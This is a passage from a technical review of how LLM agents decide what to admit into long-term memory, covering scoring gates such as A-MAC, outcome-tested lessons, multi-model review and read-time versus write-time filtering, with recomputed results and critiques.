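Agents also store lessons about how to do a task, such as "Check the injury report before forecasting a game". A support check is less useful here, because a record can show what the agent did without showing that it was a good idea. But the agent can try the lesson and see whether it passes a test, scores higher or succeeds at a task it failed before. Reward-trained memory managers learn from such outcomes during training, whereas an outcome-based gate uses them to judge each candidate lesson.

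### How one wrong example spreads

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares four admission policies on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent stores past tasks with its own solutions. When a new task arrives, the agent looks at the one to four most similar stored tasks and their solutions.

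The fixed policy kept only the 100 or 180 examples the agent started with. Add-all stored every attempt. Automatic selection stored the attempts a language model approved. Strict selection was meant to represent a human reviewer, but a program compared each answer with the known correct one.

| Policy | Health records (2,392 tasks) | Driving (2,000 tasks) | Network attacks (1,200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
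| Fixed | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Automatic selection | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Strict selection had the highest success rate on all three, but it uses correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has, so its results show what a nearly perfect check could achieve. On the driving tasks, automatic selection did worse than adding nothing to memory.

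Even a poor filter can help a lot. On the health records, automatic selection relied on the agent's own signal that it had finished. It stored about 1,780 attempts, but the agent got only about 750 tasks right, so at least 1,000 of the stored examples must have been wrong. Accuracy was still more than twice as high as with add-all.

Wrong examples do damage because agents tend to copy what they retrieve. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. If the stored solution is wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake, and if the gate stores that attempt too, the agent will find two bad examples when it next faces a similar task. To measure the effect on driving, the researchers reran each policy with the correct path in every retrieved example. The agent fell increasingly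 far behind this error-free version with add-all and automatic selection, but caught up with it under strict selection.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe "error reproduction", in which an agent follows a bad rule and then learns the same rule again from the record of what it did. Deleting the original rule may then be too late to remove the error. In most of the six settings in the paper, rules derived from runs with a harmful rule in context were harmful more often than rules derived from other runs. This doesn't prove that one harmful rule caused the next, since hard tasks could make both look harmful.

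### Live-Evo's test before storage

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, built a memory for an agent that forecasts real events. They measure each forecast with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts:

$$BS=\sum_k(\hat p_k-y_k)^2$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability the agent gave to outcome *k*, and $y_k$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The rule for admitting a lesson works as follows:

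1. The agent forecasts each question in a batch twice, once with advice drawn from its stored lessons and once without memory.
2. After the events, the system scores the forecasts and picks out the worst 30% of those that used memory.
3. A language model reviews each of these attempts and writes a candidate lesson.
4. The agent forecasts the same question again with the candidate lesson.
5. The system stores the lesson if the Brier score has fallen by more than 0.05.

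Suppose the agent gave the winner of a game a 60% chance, for a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A lesson that raises the forecast to 65% lowers the score to 0.245, so the system stores it. A lesson that raises the forecast to 62% lowers the score only to 0.289, so the system discards it.

The two forecasts in step 1 also test lessons already in the store. The retrieved lessons gain weight in later searches if the forecast with memory is better, and lose weight if it is worse.

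Over ten weeks and 500 questions, Live-Evo improved the average Brier score of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.19 to 0.14. With three other models, the improvement was about 0.01. On a second forecasting benchmark, FutureX, three of four models improved slightly and one got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues removed four parts of the system one at a time, and each removal raised the Brier score to 0.16 or 0.17. They did not remove the test in steps 4 and 5, so it is unclear how much the admission rule contributes.

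### Why one rerun is weak evidence

An agent often gets different results when it repeats the same task. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, took tasks that an agent had solved in at least two of three attempts without memory. When they ran the agent on those tasks again, still without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time. A task that failed at first can also succeed by chance on a single rerun, and a gate would then count that success in the lesson's favor.

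Live-Evo makes this problem worse by selecting the worst 30% of forecasts for a second attempt. Some of those forecasts will have been unusually bad by chance, so the second attempt would tend to be better even with a useless lesson or no lesson. A fairer test would run each question several times with the lesson and several times without it.

The rerun also uses the question the lesson came from. In a game between two teams, knowing that the forecast was bad reveals who won. A lesson such as "Don't rely so heavily on Pittsburgh's record" could therefore improve the rerun even if it is bad advice for other games.

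*VeriSkill* (2026) describes a stricter test for an agent that helps verify computer programs. The system tries each candidate lesson on other cases with the same type of failure, then admits it only if it raises the success rate on a separate set of validation tasks. The test shows whether a lesson works beyond its original task, but requires many more runs.

*ScienceCUA* (2026) addresses a different source of error, in which one skill gets credit for another's effect. Its system tests each new or revised skill alone, in a fresh session that contains nothing from earlier attempts. The task's own evaluator determines which skills pass, and the system archives those that fail. However, a single success on the original task is still enough for admission.

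### Success does not show which step mattered

A run can contain dozens of actions, and a pass or fail at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. Lee and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent had to examine a pencil under a lamp. It turned on the lamp while the pencil lay on the desk, but finished the task only when it picked the pencil up. From this and other successful runs, a memory system called ExpeL derived the rule that the object could be "either on the surface or in your hand". On a later task, which the agent had solved without memory, it turned on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task complete and failed.

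The test may also be too weak. For the coding-agent memories that GovMem's reviewers rejected, the passing tests had often not checked the memory's claim at all.

Requiring repeated success guards against luck. In *Reflect After Failure* (2026), a pattern of actions becomes a candidate skill only if it appears in at least *m* episodes and a large enough share of them succeed. With a minimum of five episodes and a required success rate of 80%, for example, a pattern would need to appear in at least four successful episodes. The system then tries out the skill before using it regularly.

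Repetition doesn't help if the agent misreads every success in the same way, and the lamp rule came from several successful runs. A useless routine can also have a high success rate if the agent mostly uses it on easy tasks. To detect this, a gate needs the agent's success rate without the routine, which Live-Evo's forecasts without memory provide.

A correct lesson may not suit the next task. In a case from *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent had to check the statistics in a research paper. It retrieved a memory of a successful task on the same paper, but that task was to compare the paper's data processing with its code. The agent skipped several of the necessary calculations and scored 0.333.

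An admission gate can prevent only some of the failures that occur when an agent uses memory. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model traced 70 to a wrong lesson and 114 to a valid lesson that the agent misapplied, misread or followed instead of a better one. The other 171 had no clear link to memory. A gate that rejected every false lesson would therefore have addressed at most a fifth of these failures.

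### Review by several models

A model that judges its own attempts may approve mistakes it made in them. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the Self-Confirmation Trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. For example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules forbid, and the payment fails. The agent then attributes the failure to the order of its actions and stores advice to try a different order.

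In the execute-distill-verify method (EDV), two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four runs, giving priority to the one that best followed the rules, and proposes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately. They check that the evidence supports it, that it follows the task's rules, and that it gives specific advice for a stated situation. They can also reject redundant lessons. A lesson enters the store only if both models approve it.

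EDV needs neither a correct answer nor a rerun, so it can work where results arrive late or not at all. But it can't detect when a plausible lesson fails in practice.

Zhu and colleagues tested the review on a pool of candidates that people had labeled as correct or incorrect.

| Rule | Correct lessons stored | Wrong lessons stored | Share of store that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
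| First reviewer only | 90% | 40% | 10.0% |
| Second reviewer only | 88% | 32% | 8.3% |
| Both must approve | 82% | 12% | 3.5% |

Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would approve about 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, so there is no sign in this pool that they tended to make the same mistakes. That may not hold elsewhere, because these customer-service tasks had written rules to check against and many domains have none.

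The review had a smaller effect on task success than on the quality of the store. On retail tasks that the system had already practiced, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 87.1% with EDV's lessons before review, and 88.6% with the lessons after review. When one model filled every role, the success rate was 86.6–87.1%.

Zhu and colleagues selected cases in which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs with the wrong lesson, 55% with the lesson removed, and 65% with it corrected. Because they chose these cases for containing a harmful lesson, the average effect of a wrong lesson is probably smaller.

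Rejecting good lessons can lower an agent's success rate more than admitting bad ones. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It solved 23% without any skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is only about one task. If this pattern is typical, a gate that rejects 18% of correct lessons, as EDV's did, loses a substantial part of their benefit.

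A stronger model can also act as the reviewer. When GPT-5.5 screened each new skill for an online shopping agent, the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But an agent that wrote new advice for each task from its past runs, and discarded it afterward, reached 56.0%. Adding the screened skills to that agent lowered its success rate to 44.0%. Advice written for the task at hand may fit better than a general lesson, even one that has passed review.

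### What to keep from failures

Storing lessons only from successful runs discards what an agent could learn from its mistakes. In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested admission rules on an agent that calls software tools and runs on the small model Qwen3-8B. Its success rate was 40.3% without memory, 40.8% when it added lessons from every new run, and 44.3% when it added them only from successful runs. They then let the agent retry each failed task up to three times and stored the lesson from a failure only if a retry succeeded. The success rate rose to 45.0%, but that 0.7-point gain is small enough to be noise.

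Lee and colleagues got the opposite result. On crafting tasks in Minecraft and simulated science experiments, lessons from failed runs were more useful than lessons from successful ones, and using both was best. But lessons from failed runs also did more harm. With only those lessons, the agent failed 9.3–9.4% of the tasks it could normally solve without memory. Giving the agent access to the original runs lowered this rate to 7.1% on the crafting tasks and 8.9% on the science experiments.

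The two results may differ because diagnosing a failure is difficult, and Lee and colleagues used a newer and probably much stronger model to write the lessons. Cao and colleagues found that a larger model wrote better lessons, which raised the success rate of the same small agent from 44.5% to 47.8%. A gate could therefore accept lessons from failures more readily when a capable model has written them.

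A gate can also limit what the agent may store as a lesson from a failure. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) separates diagnostic lessons, which record what failed and what to inspect next time, from corrective lessons, which also recommend an action. Corrective lessons need direct evidence of what caused the failure. After a failed upload, for example, the agent could store "Check the file size if an upload fails" on fairly weak evidence, but it would need direct evidence that the file size caused the failure to store "Split files before uploading them".

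Some failures come from the task itself. In *PREPING* (2026), an agent practices on tasks that a model invented, and some of these tasks are impossible with the available tools. The admission gate rejects runs on impossible tasks but accepts failed attempts at feasible ones. The agent's success or failure affects only what lesson the system draws from the run.

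## Combining signals into one admission score

Most gates use several signals, so they need a rule for candidates that score high on one signal and low on another. A common choice is a weighted sum, which Zahn and Chana use to combine source reputation, novelty and verification labels. The most fully described example is A-MAC, which Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday published in March 2026.

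### How A-MAC scores a candidate

A-MAC adds five signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$S(m)=w_1U(m)+w_2C(m)+w_3N(m)+w_4R(m)+w_5T(m)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The gate admits a candidate if its score is at least the threshold θ.

| Signal | How A-MAC computes it |
|---|---|
| Utility *U* | A language model rates whether the candidate is actionable, helps with likely follow-up questions, or records a lasting preference or constraint |
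| Confidence *C* | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) with the best-matching turn in the conversation |
| Novelty *N* | 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to a stored memory |
| Recency *R* | $e^{-0.01\tau}$, where τ is the number of hours since someone mentioned the fact |
| Type prior *T* | Rules based on wording and parts of speech, which favor stable facts over passing states |

The recency score halves about every 69 hours. If the gate runs as soon as someone speaks, recency is close to 1 for every candidate and can't help choose between them. Zeph's *admission.rs* (2026), an independent open-source version of A-MAC, therefore fixes recency at 1 during writing and applies the decay at retrieval. The constant recency term adds the same amount to every admission score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

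Zhang and colleagues do not report their fitted weights, so the weights below are illustrative. The threshold is 0.55, the best value in their tests. Suppose a user wrote "I'm allergic to penicillin" and "I'm tired today" an hour ago.

| Signal | Illustrative weight | "User is allergic to penicillin" | "User is tired today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Confidence | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
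| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Recency | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Type prior | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **Score** | | **0.86** | **0.41** |

The gate stores the statement about the allergy and rejects the one about tiredness. The confidence and recency values are calculated from the formulas, while the other values are invented. The user stated the allergy directly, but it gets only 0.67 for confidence because the extractor changed "I'm" to "User is". More than half of the gap between the two scores comes from the type prior.

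### Conflicts with stored memories

If a candidate passes the threshold, A-MAC looks for a stored memory with different content but a similarity to the candidate above 0.85. In the paper's text, the gate keeps whichever version scores higher and merges the two. In the pseudocode, the gate does this only if the new candidate scores higher. Otherwise it adds the candidate as a separate memory, so the store holds both versions.

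A correction will often score lower than the memory it corrects. A similarity above 0.85 means a novelty below 0.15, but the old memory may have had a novelty of 0.9 when it entered the store. With the illustrative weights, this difference lowers the correction's score by more than 0.11 relative to the old memory's, while age can lower the old memory's score by at most 0.10. If the gate keeps the old novelty value and the other signals are equal, the old memory "User lives in Boston" scores higher than the new "User lives in Denver", however long ago the user moved. The rule in the text would then favor Boston, and the pseudocode would store both cities.

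### Results and ablation

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights on conversations labeled to show which candidates deserved admission. They tried many combinations of weights and thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, and kept the one with the highest average F1 in five-fold cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the data in turn for scoring. They then compared A-MAC with other policies on a separate test set of 225 candidates.

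| Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30% chance of admission | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 | under 1 ms |
| MemGPT | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 2,765 ms |
| MemoryBank | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 2,843 ms |
| A-MAC's signals with equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 | 2,916 ms |
| A-Mem | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 3,831 ms |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 | 2,644 ms |

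A-MAC had the highest F1 and took 31% less time than A-Mem, which needs several language-model calls per candidate. The MemGPT and MemoryBank results come from scoring rules that combine signals such as recency and importance. They are weak evidence about the original systems, because MemoryBank filtered very little before storage and MemGPT let the model choose what to store.

An ablation showed that the type prior mattered most for matching the labels:

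| Signal removed | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | |
| Type prior | 0.476 | 0.107 |
| Novelty | 0.555 | 0.028 |
| Utility | 0.560 | 0.023 |
| Confidence | 0.568 | 0.015 |
| Recency | 0.570 | 0.013 |

The utility rating accounts for nearly all of A-MAC's time per candidate. Without it, A-MAC would still have a higher F1 than A-Mem. For an agent that handles many messages, a gain of 0.023 in F1 may not justify a decision that takes forty times as long.

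A signal can be useful even if removing it causes only a small loss. The utility prompt asks about lasting preferences, which the type prior also favors, so each can partly replace the other. The value of the confidence signal also depends on how many invented candidates the test contained, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

### Working backward from the ratios

The paper gives precision and recall but not the underlying counts, which can be inferred because they must be whole numbers. The smallest set that fits every row of the comparison has 36 candidates that deserve admission. A-MAC would then have admitted 84 candidates, 35 of them deserving, and A-Mem would have admitted 97, including all 36. A-MAC's entire advantage would be 12 fewer false admissions, and it would have missed one deserving candidate that A-Mem admitted.

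Doubling all the counts gives the same ratios and fits the other details better. The random policy would then have admitted 72 of the 225 candidates, or 32%, instead of 16%. The ablation's F1 of 0.570 is also impossible with 36 deserving candidates but possible with 72. With the doubled counts, A-MAC made 24 fewer false admissions than A-Mem and lost two memories. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with counts this low, the smaller differences in the ablation could easily be noise.

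A more serious problem appears when they split the test set by subject. A-MAC's F1 was 0.482 on 127 candidates from personal conversations and 0.338 on 98 from professional ones. Together these make up 225 candidates, but the two results cannot combine to give 0.583. F1 can also be written as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{deserving candidates admitted}}{\text{candidates admitted}+\text{deserving candidates}}$$

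Combining two groups adds the numerators and denominators of their F1 scores, so the F1 for the full set should lie between the groups' scores of 0.338 and 0.482. The main result is outside this range, so either it and the split use different candidates, labels or settings, or one of them is wrong. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so A-MAC's lead of 0.042 over A-Mem is weak evidence that it is the better gate.

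### Where the labels came from

Every number in these tables depends on the labels, but their origin is unclear. Zhang and colleagues call them "ground-truth admission labels" and give LoCoMo as the source of the conversations. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), who introduced that benchmark in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, mark the turns that contain the answer to each question but describe no admission labels. Zhang and colleagues could have derived labels from those marks by counting a candidate as worth admitting if it came from a marked turn, but they don't say whether they did this, or whether people or a model assigned the labels.

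The conversations don't match either. LoCoMo has 10 conversations, averaging 588 turns over 27 sessions, while Zhang and colleagues describe 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns each. They may have treated single sessions as conversations, since a LoCoMo session averages about 22 turns. But that wouldn't explain why their data include technical support and research collaboration, because LoCoMo's dialogues are about the personal lives of invented characters.

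The interpretation of the ablation depends on where the labels came from. If they came from benchmark questions, the type prior may have done well because the questions mostly concerned stable facts. If annotators were told to favor preferences and identity, the type prior would match the labels because it follows nearly the same rule. A high F1 would not show that the stored memories were true in either case.

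Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) give a better-documented procedure in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation*. They put 30 differently worded questions on each of about 201,000 facts to the model Qwen3-8B, first without the fact in its context and then with it. They counted a fact as worth storing if it turned at least one of the 30 answers from wrong to right, and 76.5% of the facts met this standard.

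These labels have a clear meaning, but only for one model. After Li and colleagues trained the model on some of the facts, 10,683 of 30,203 held-out facts no longer needed storing because the model could now answer without them. Another 1,752 facts that it had previously known now needed storing. The method is also harder to apply to personal facts, since a model will rarely know a user's allergies in advance.

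### Choosing the threshold

Zhang and colleagues tested several thresholds on the data they used to fit the weights. In each row below, the number of deserving candidates is the published precision multiplied by the number admitted.

| Threshold | Admitted, of 100 | Deserving, of 36 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 36 | 0.360 | 0.529 |
| 0.50 | 93 | 35 | 0.376 | 0.543 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 34 | 0.410 | 0.571 |
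| 0.60 | 76 | 30 | 0.395 | 0.536 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 21 | 0.368 | 0.452 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 16 | 0.381 | 0.410 |

At a threshold of 0.30, the gate rejects nothing and has an F1 of 0.529. A policy that stores everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of candidates that deserve storage, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.36, that is 0.529. The best threshold raises F1 by only 0.042. The main comparison should have included a policy that stores everything, because without one it is hard to tell how much the gates helped.

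The score identifies some of the worst candidates but doesn't rank the rest well. Only 2 of the 17 candidates below 0.55 deserved storage. Between 0.55 and 0.70, 18 of 41 deserved it (44%), and at 0.70 or above, 16 of 42 (38%). Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70 would exclude more than half of the deserving candidates that had passed, and precision would fall slightly.

Maximizing F1 also hides a judgment about harm. Suppose that losing a deserving memory does *k* times as much harm as a false admission. The total harm on these 100 candidates is then:

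- 49 + 2*k* with a threshold of 0.55
- 64 if the gate stores everything
- 36*k* if it stores nothing

The best policy depends on *k*, the harm of a lost memory relative to that of a false admission. If the two errors are equally harmful, storing nothing is best, with 36 errors, while every threshold in the table gives at least 46. If *k* is between about 1.4 and 7.5, a threshold of 0.55 does less harm than storing nothing or using any other threshold in the table. If *k* is 10, the agent should store everything.

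Li and colleagues put the cost of storage directly into the decision. Their system, a write router, learns to predict the reward for storing a fact:

$$r(\text{write})=\mathrm{EM}(\text{write})-\mathrm{EM}(\text{discard})-\lambda_s$$

EM is the share of later answers that exactly match the reference, and $\lambda_s$ is a storage penalty. Discarding a fact has a reward of 0. With $\lambda_s = 0.08$, the router should store a fact only if doing so is expected to raise accuracy on questions about that fact by more than 8 percentage points. A small model screens every fact and passes a fact to a larger model if the expected improvement in the decision is worth the extra computation.

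| Policy | Facts stored | Admission F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Simple classifier (logistic regression) | 68.5% | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| Write router, penalty 0.20 | 64.8% | 87.8% | 84.0% |
| Write router, penalty 0.08 | 77.0% | 91.3% | 86.4% |

The penalty is easier to choose than A-MAC's threshold because it is the gain in accuracy that justifies storing one more fact. F1 is an incomplete guide to choosing a gate. The simple classifier had a higher admission F1 than storing everything, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly with the classifier. A gate gets a higher F1 for discarding facts the model can already supply without memory, even when keeping them does no harm. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026) points out that the A-MAC evaluation covers admission quality but not the agent's later performance.

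A threshold can also change as the store fills up. Zhang and Li tried this with their support check, ConsistencyGate:

$$\tau^*=\tau_{\min}+(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})\frac{|M|}{C}$$

Here |*M*| is the number of stored memories and *C* is the store's capacity. With limits of 0.4 and 0.8, the gate starts lenient and becomes stricter as the store fills. On the paper's synthetic texts, 5.9% of the facts it admitted were false, compared with 1.2% at a fixed threshold of 0.7. How full the store is doesn't affect whether a source supports a claim, so there is little reason to accept weaker support early on. A changing threshold makes more sense for usefulness, since each memory takes up space that another could use.

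### Sums and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a strong signal can make up for a weak one. This is reasonable for some pairs of signals. For example, a very useful fact may be worth storing even if it resembles another memory. Making up for weak evidence this way is much less reasonable, because usefulness doesn't make an invented fact true.

Suppose the extractor invents "User is allergic to peanuts" after a conversation that never touched on allergies. Give this candidate the same values as the penicillin allergy in the example above, but a confidence of 0. Its score is 0.76, well above the threshold of 0.55. Even with no support at all, a candidate can score up to $1-w_C$, where $w_C$ is the weight of confidence. Low confidence can therefore guarantee rejection only if

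$$w_C>1-\theta$$

With a threshold of 0.55, confidence would need a weight above 0.45, nearly as much as the other four signals together.

Small factual errors are even harder to catch with a sum. Zhang and Li give the example of a source in which Alice graduated in 2012 and a candidate memory in which she graduated in 2015. The false version is just as relevant, novel and recent as the true one. Their description of A-MAC leaves out its confidence signal, but that signal would barely help. Three of the four words in "Alice graduated in 2015" match the source, so the candidate's confidence would be 0.75 instead of 1, which lowers the total score by less than 0.04 at the illustrative weight of 0.15.

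An admission score depends heavily on how the developer computes each signal. In Zeph, for example, the confidence score starts at 1 and loses 0.1 for each phrase such as "maybe" or "I think". An invented allergy stated plainly scores 1, while a user's honest "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" scores 0.9. With the weights and threshold in one of its software tests, Zeph admits even an exact repetition of a confidently worded assistant message if the model rates its utility at 0.2 or more.

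The alternative is a veto, under which failing any one check keeps a candidate out. ConsistencyGate works this way, as does the checker in A-MemGuard, a system that *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests on memory shared between agents. The checker compares a candidate with its cited sources and the five most similar memories visible to it. It shares the candidate only if every check passes, and otherwise keeps it private. If there is nothing to check the candidate against, it requests evidence.

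Vetoes reject more true memories, and the losses grow with each added check. If five independent checks each pass 90% of valid candidates, only 59% pass all five. A veto also needs a more accurate signal than a sum does, because no other signal can offset its errors. Word overlap would make a bad veto because it misses paraphrases. Novelty would too, because a novelty check can reject corrections as repetitions. A language model's judgment of whether a memory is supported would make a better veto, although ConsistencyGate's check still rejected 21 of 50 correct facts on LoCoMo.

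A gate can avoid some of these losses by sending doubtful cases for another check. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that rates records of an agent's past tasks on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson generalizes. The system combines these ratings into one of three labels: verified success, verified failure or uncertain. It also computes an uncertainty score, which rises as the combined rating gets closer to the uncertain range and as the criteria disagree more. A plain average would hide the disagreement, because ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two ratings of 0.5. If the uncertainty score is high, the system examines the record again, once for evidence and once for risk.

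Fixed rules can also make the required evidence depend on the kind of fact. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a language model labels each memory with attributes such as its subject, how certain it is and whether it is temporary, and a separate program applies rules to those labels. This system runs when a question arrives, but a write gate could split the work the same way. For example, it could store a health fact only if the user stated it directly, but accept an inferred taste in films. A-MAC's sum can't express that rule, because it gives confidence the same weight for every type of fact.

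## Which signals separate correct facts from false ones

A-MAC's labels mark which candidates deserved storage, not which were true. In March 2026, Zahn and Chana tested a gate much more directly on truth. They mixed correct facts with false ones, used the gate to select which to store, and measured how often a language model then answered questions correctly.

### How the gate scores a fact

The system stores "knowledge objects", which can be anything from one fact to a whole document. In the experiments each is a single fact with a record of its source. The gate adds up three signals to get what Zahn and Chana call a salience score, which here means the whole combined score:

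$$S(K)=w_1 s_{\text{rep}}(K)+w_2 s_{\text{nov}}(K)+w_3 s_{\text{src}}(K)$$

Source reputation, $s_{\text{rep}}$, reflects the contributor's verification status, past accuracy and institution. Novelty, $s_{\text{nov}}$, is A-MAC's nearest-memory measure. The source label, $s_{\text{src}}$, is a quality tier based on peer review, institutional backing and independent corroboration. Reputation and label therefore draw on much of the same information. Reputation has the largest weight, but the paper doesn't give the values of the weights.

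Suppose the weights are 0.5 for reputation, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for the label, and the threshold is 0.6. A statement from a peer-reviewed paper, with reputation 0.9, novelty 0.3 and label 1, scores 0.81 and enters the store. A statement from an unknown website, with reputation 0.2, novelty 0.9 and label 0, scores 0.28 and is rejected. It would get the same score whether it was true or false, because the score depends only on the source and the similarity to other facts.

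Zahn and Chana recommend starting with a threshold of at least 0.6 and lowering it if the gate rejects too many valid facts. They favor a strict threshold because the system can restore rejected facts from an archive, while a false fact in the active store keeps interfering with searches. In their tests, archiving rejected facts gave the same accuracy as deleting them because both left the same facts in the active store. Archiving helps only if something later moves a fact back, and they did not test a rule for doing so.

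### Version chains

The archive also holds facts that newer ones have replaced. When an update arrives, the system links the old and new records in both directions, then moves the old one to the archive. In the paper's example, "Tim Cook" replaces "Steve Jobs" as a company's chief executive in 2011. An ordinary search finds Cook, and following the link back finds Jobs.

Zahn and Chana tested this with 50 concepts that each had three versions. The linked store answered every question about earlier values. A store that overwrote those values answered none, which follows from the design because it no longer contained the answers. The test also supplied updates already grouped by concept, whereas a working agent has to recognize that two statements are about the same thing.

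*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that stores facts in named slots and marks a fact as replaced only if an active fact occupies the same slot. This lets it distinguish an outdated fact from one that is merely irrelevant to the question. But Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, reports that one system filed a permanent allergy under "health state" and then replaced it with a passing cold. With a version chain, the allergy would at least be recoverable.

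Yadav's tests showed that a model that sees both versions of a changed fact may answer with the outdated one, so replaced facts should stay out of normal search. How a system presents a fact's history may also matter. In Spencer's tests, a system that wrote the earlier value into the text of the new record answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly. A system that kept the versions as separate linked records answered 72 correctly, apparently because it showed the model outdated values again. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

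### The 50-item test

The smallest test has 10 correct facts from high-reputation sources and 40 distractors from low-reputation ones. Zahn and Chana wrote the distractors to be very similar to the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered from the facts the search returned, then judged its own answers.

When the system stored all 50 facts, accuracy over three runs averaged 13.3%, which fits four correct answers out of 30. With the gate, accuracy was 100% in every run. The gate admitted all ten correct facts and two to four distractors. This raised the share of correct facts in the store from a fifth to about three-quarters, which was enough for the model to pick them out.

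The experimenters made the source information match the truth very closely, so the gain shows what a gate can do with information that reliable.

### Three larger tests

For a more realistic test, Zahn and Chana took 73 facts from Wikipedia about 20 countries, scientists, companies, cities and historical figures. They made 292 distractors by swapping facts between subjects and having Claude Haiku invent others. Over five runs, accuracy was 85.2% with everything stored and 98.1% with the gate. The gate admitted all 73 correct facts and 29 to 37 of the distractors.

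Claude had already learned many of these facts in training, so two further tests used facts it could not have learned there. One test used 100 invented measurements of how strongly a drug binds to a target in the body. A hash function generated an arbitrary number for each drug-target pair, and permuting the drugs and targets produced the distractors. The other test used 51 claims from 40 recent arXiv preprints in fields such as condensed matter physics and computational biology. Its 400 distractors included claims with numbers swapped between papers.

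A last experiment added the invented drug facts in ten batches, each with 50 correct facts and 200 distractors. The ungated store grew from 250 facts to 2,500, but its accuracy fell only from 68% to 63%. The gated store ended with about 496 facts and an accuracy of 97%. The number of distractors per correct fact seems to matter much more than the size of the store, at least at this scale.

### Filtering when the question arrives

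A system can also store everything and filter at read time, once it has a question. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet score each retrieved passage for relevance and correctness before using it. They call this Self-RAG, after a 2023 method, but they only approximate that method with a prompt.

The original method, *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), trains a model to generate special markers along with its text. The markers indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer, and how useful the answer is. A passage can be relevant and support the answer but still be false, as when a false statement about a drug supports a wrong answer to a question about that drug. The trained filter might have done worse here than the prompted one, which was also asked about correctness, although training could have made its judgments more consistent.

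The table shows accuracy as the number of distractors per correct fact rises.

| Test | Distractors per fact | Store everything | Read-time filter | Write gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 4 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| | 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 2 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| | 4 | 84.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| | 8 | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
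| Recent papers | 2 | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| | 4 | 71.6% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| | 8 | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Invented drug facts | 2 | 98.6% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| | 4 | 63.0% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| | 8 | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |

With two distractors per fact, either kind of filtering makes little difference. With eight, the write gate beats storing everything by 25 points on Wikipedia, 48 on the recent papers and 65 on the invented drug facts. Zahn and Chana conclude that a gate is most useful when the model can't rely on its own knowledge, and the ranking of these three gains is consistent with that.

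The drug test may measure how well the system finds the right record among similar ones more than how well it separates true facts from false ones. With everything stored and two distractors per fact, the model was right 98.6% of the time about numbers it could not have known. If the distractors had given rival values for the same drug and target, it should have been right about a third of the time. Most of them probably named a different drug or target, or something else in the text gave the correct fact away.

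### Why read-time filtering collapsed on one test

The paper's most prominent result, the drop from 100% to 0% on the synthetic set, comes from a single run at each ratio. The 16.7% in the table suggests that there were only six questions, since one correct answer out of six gives that figure.

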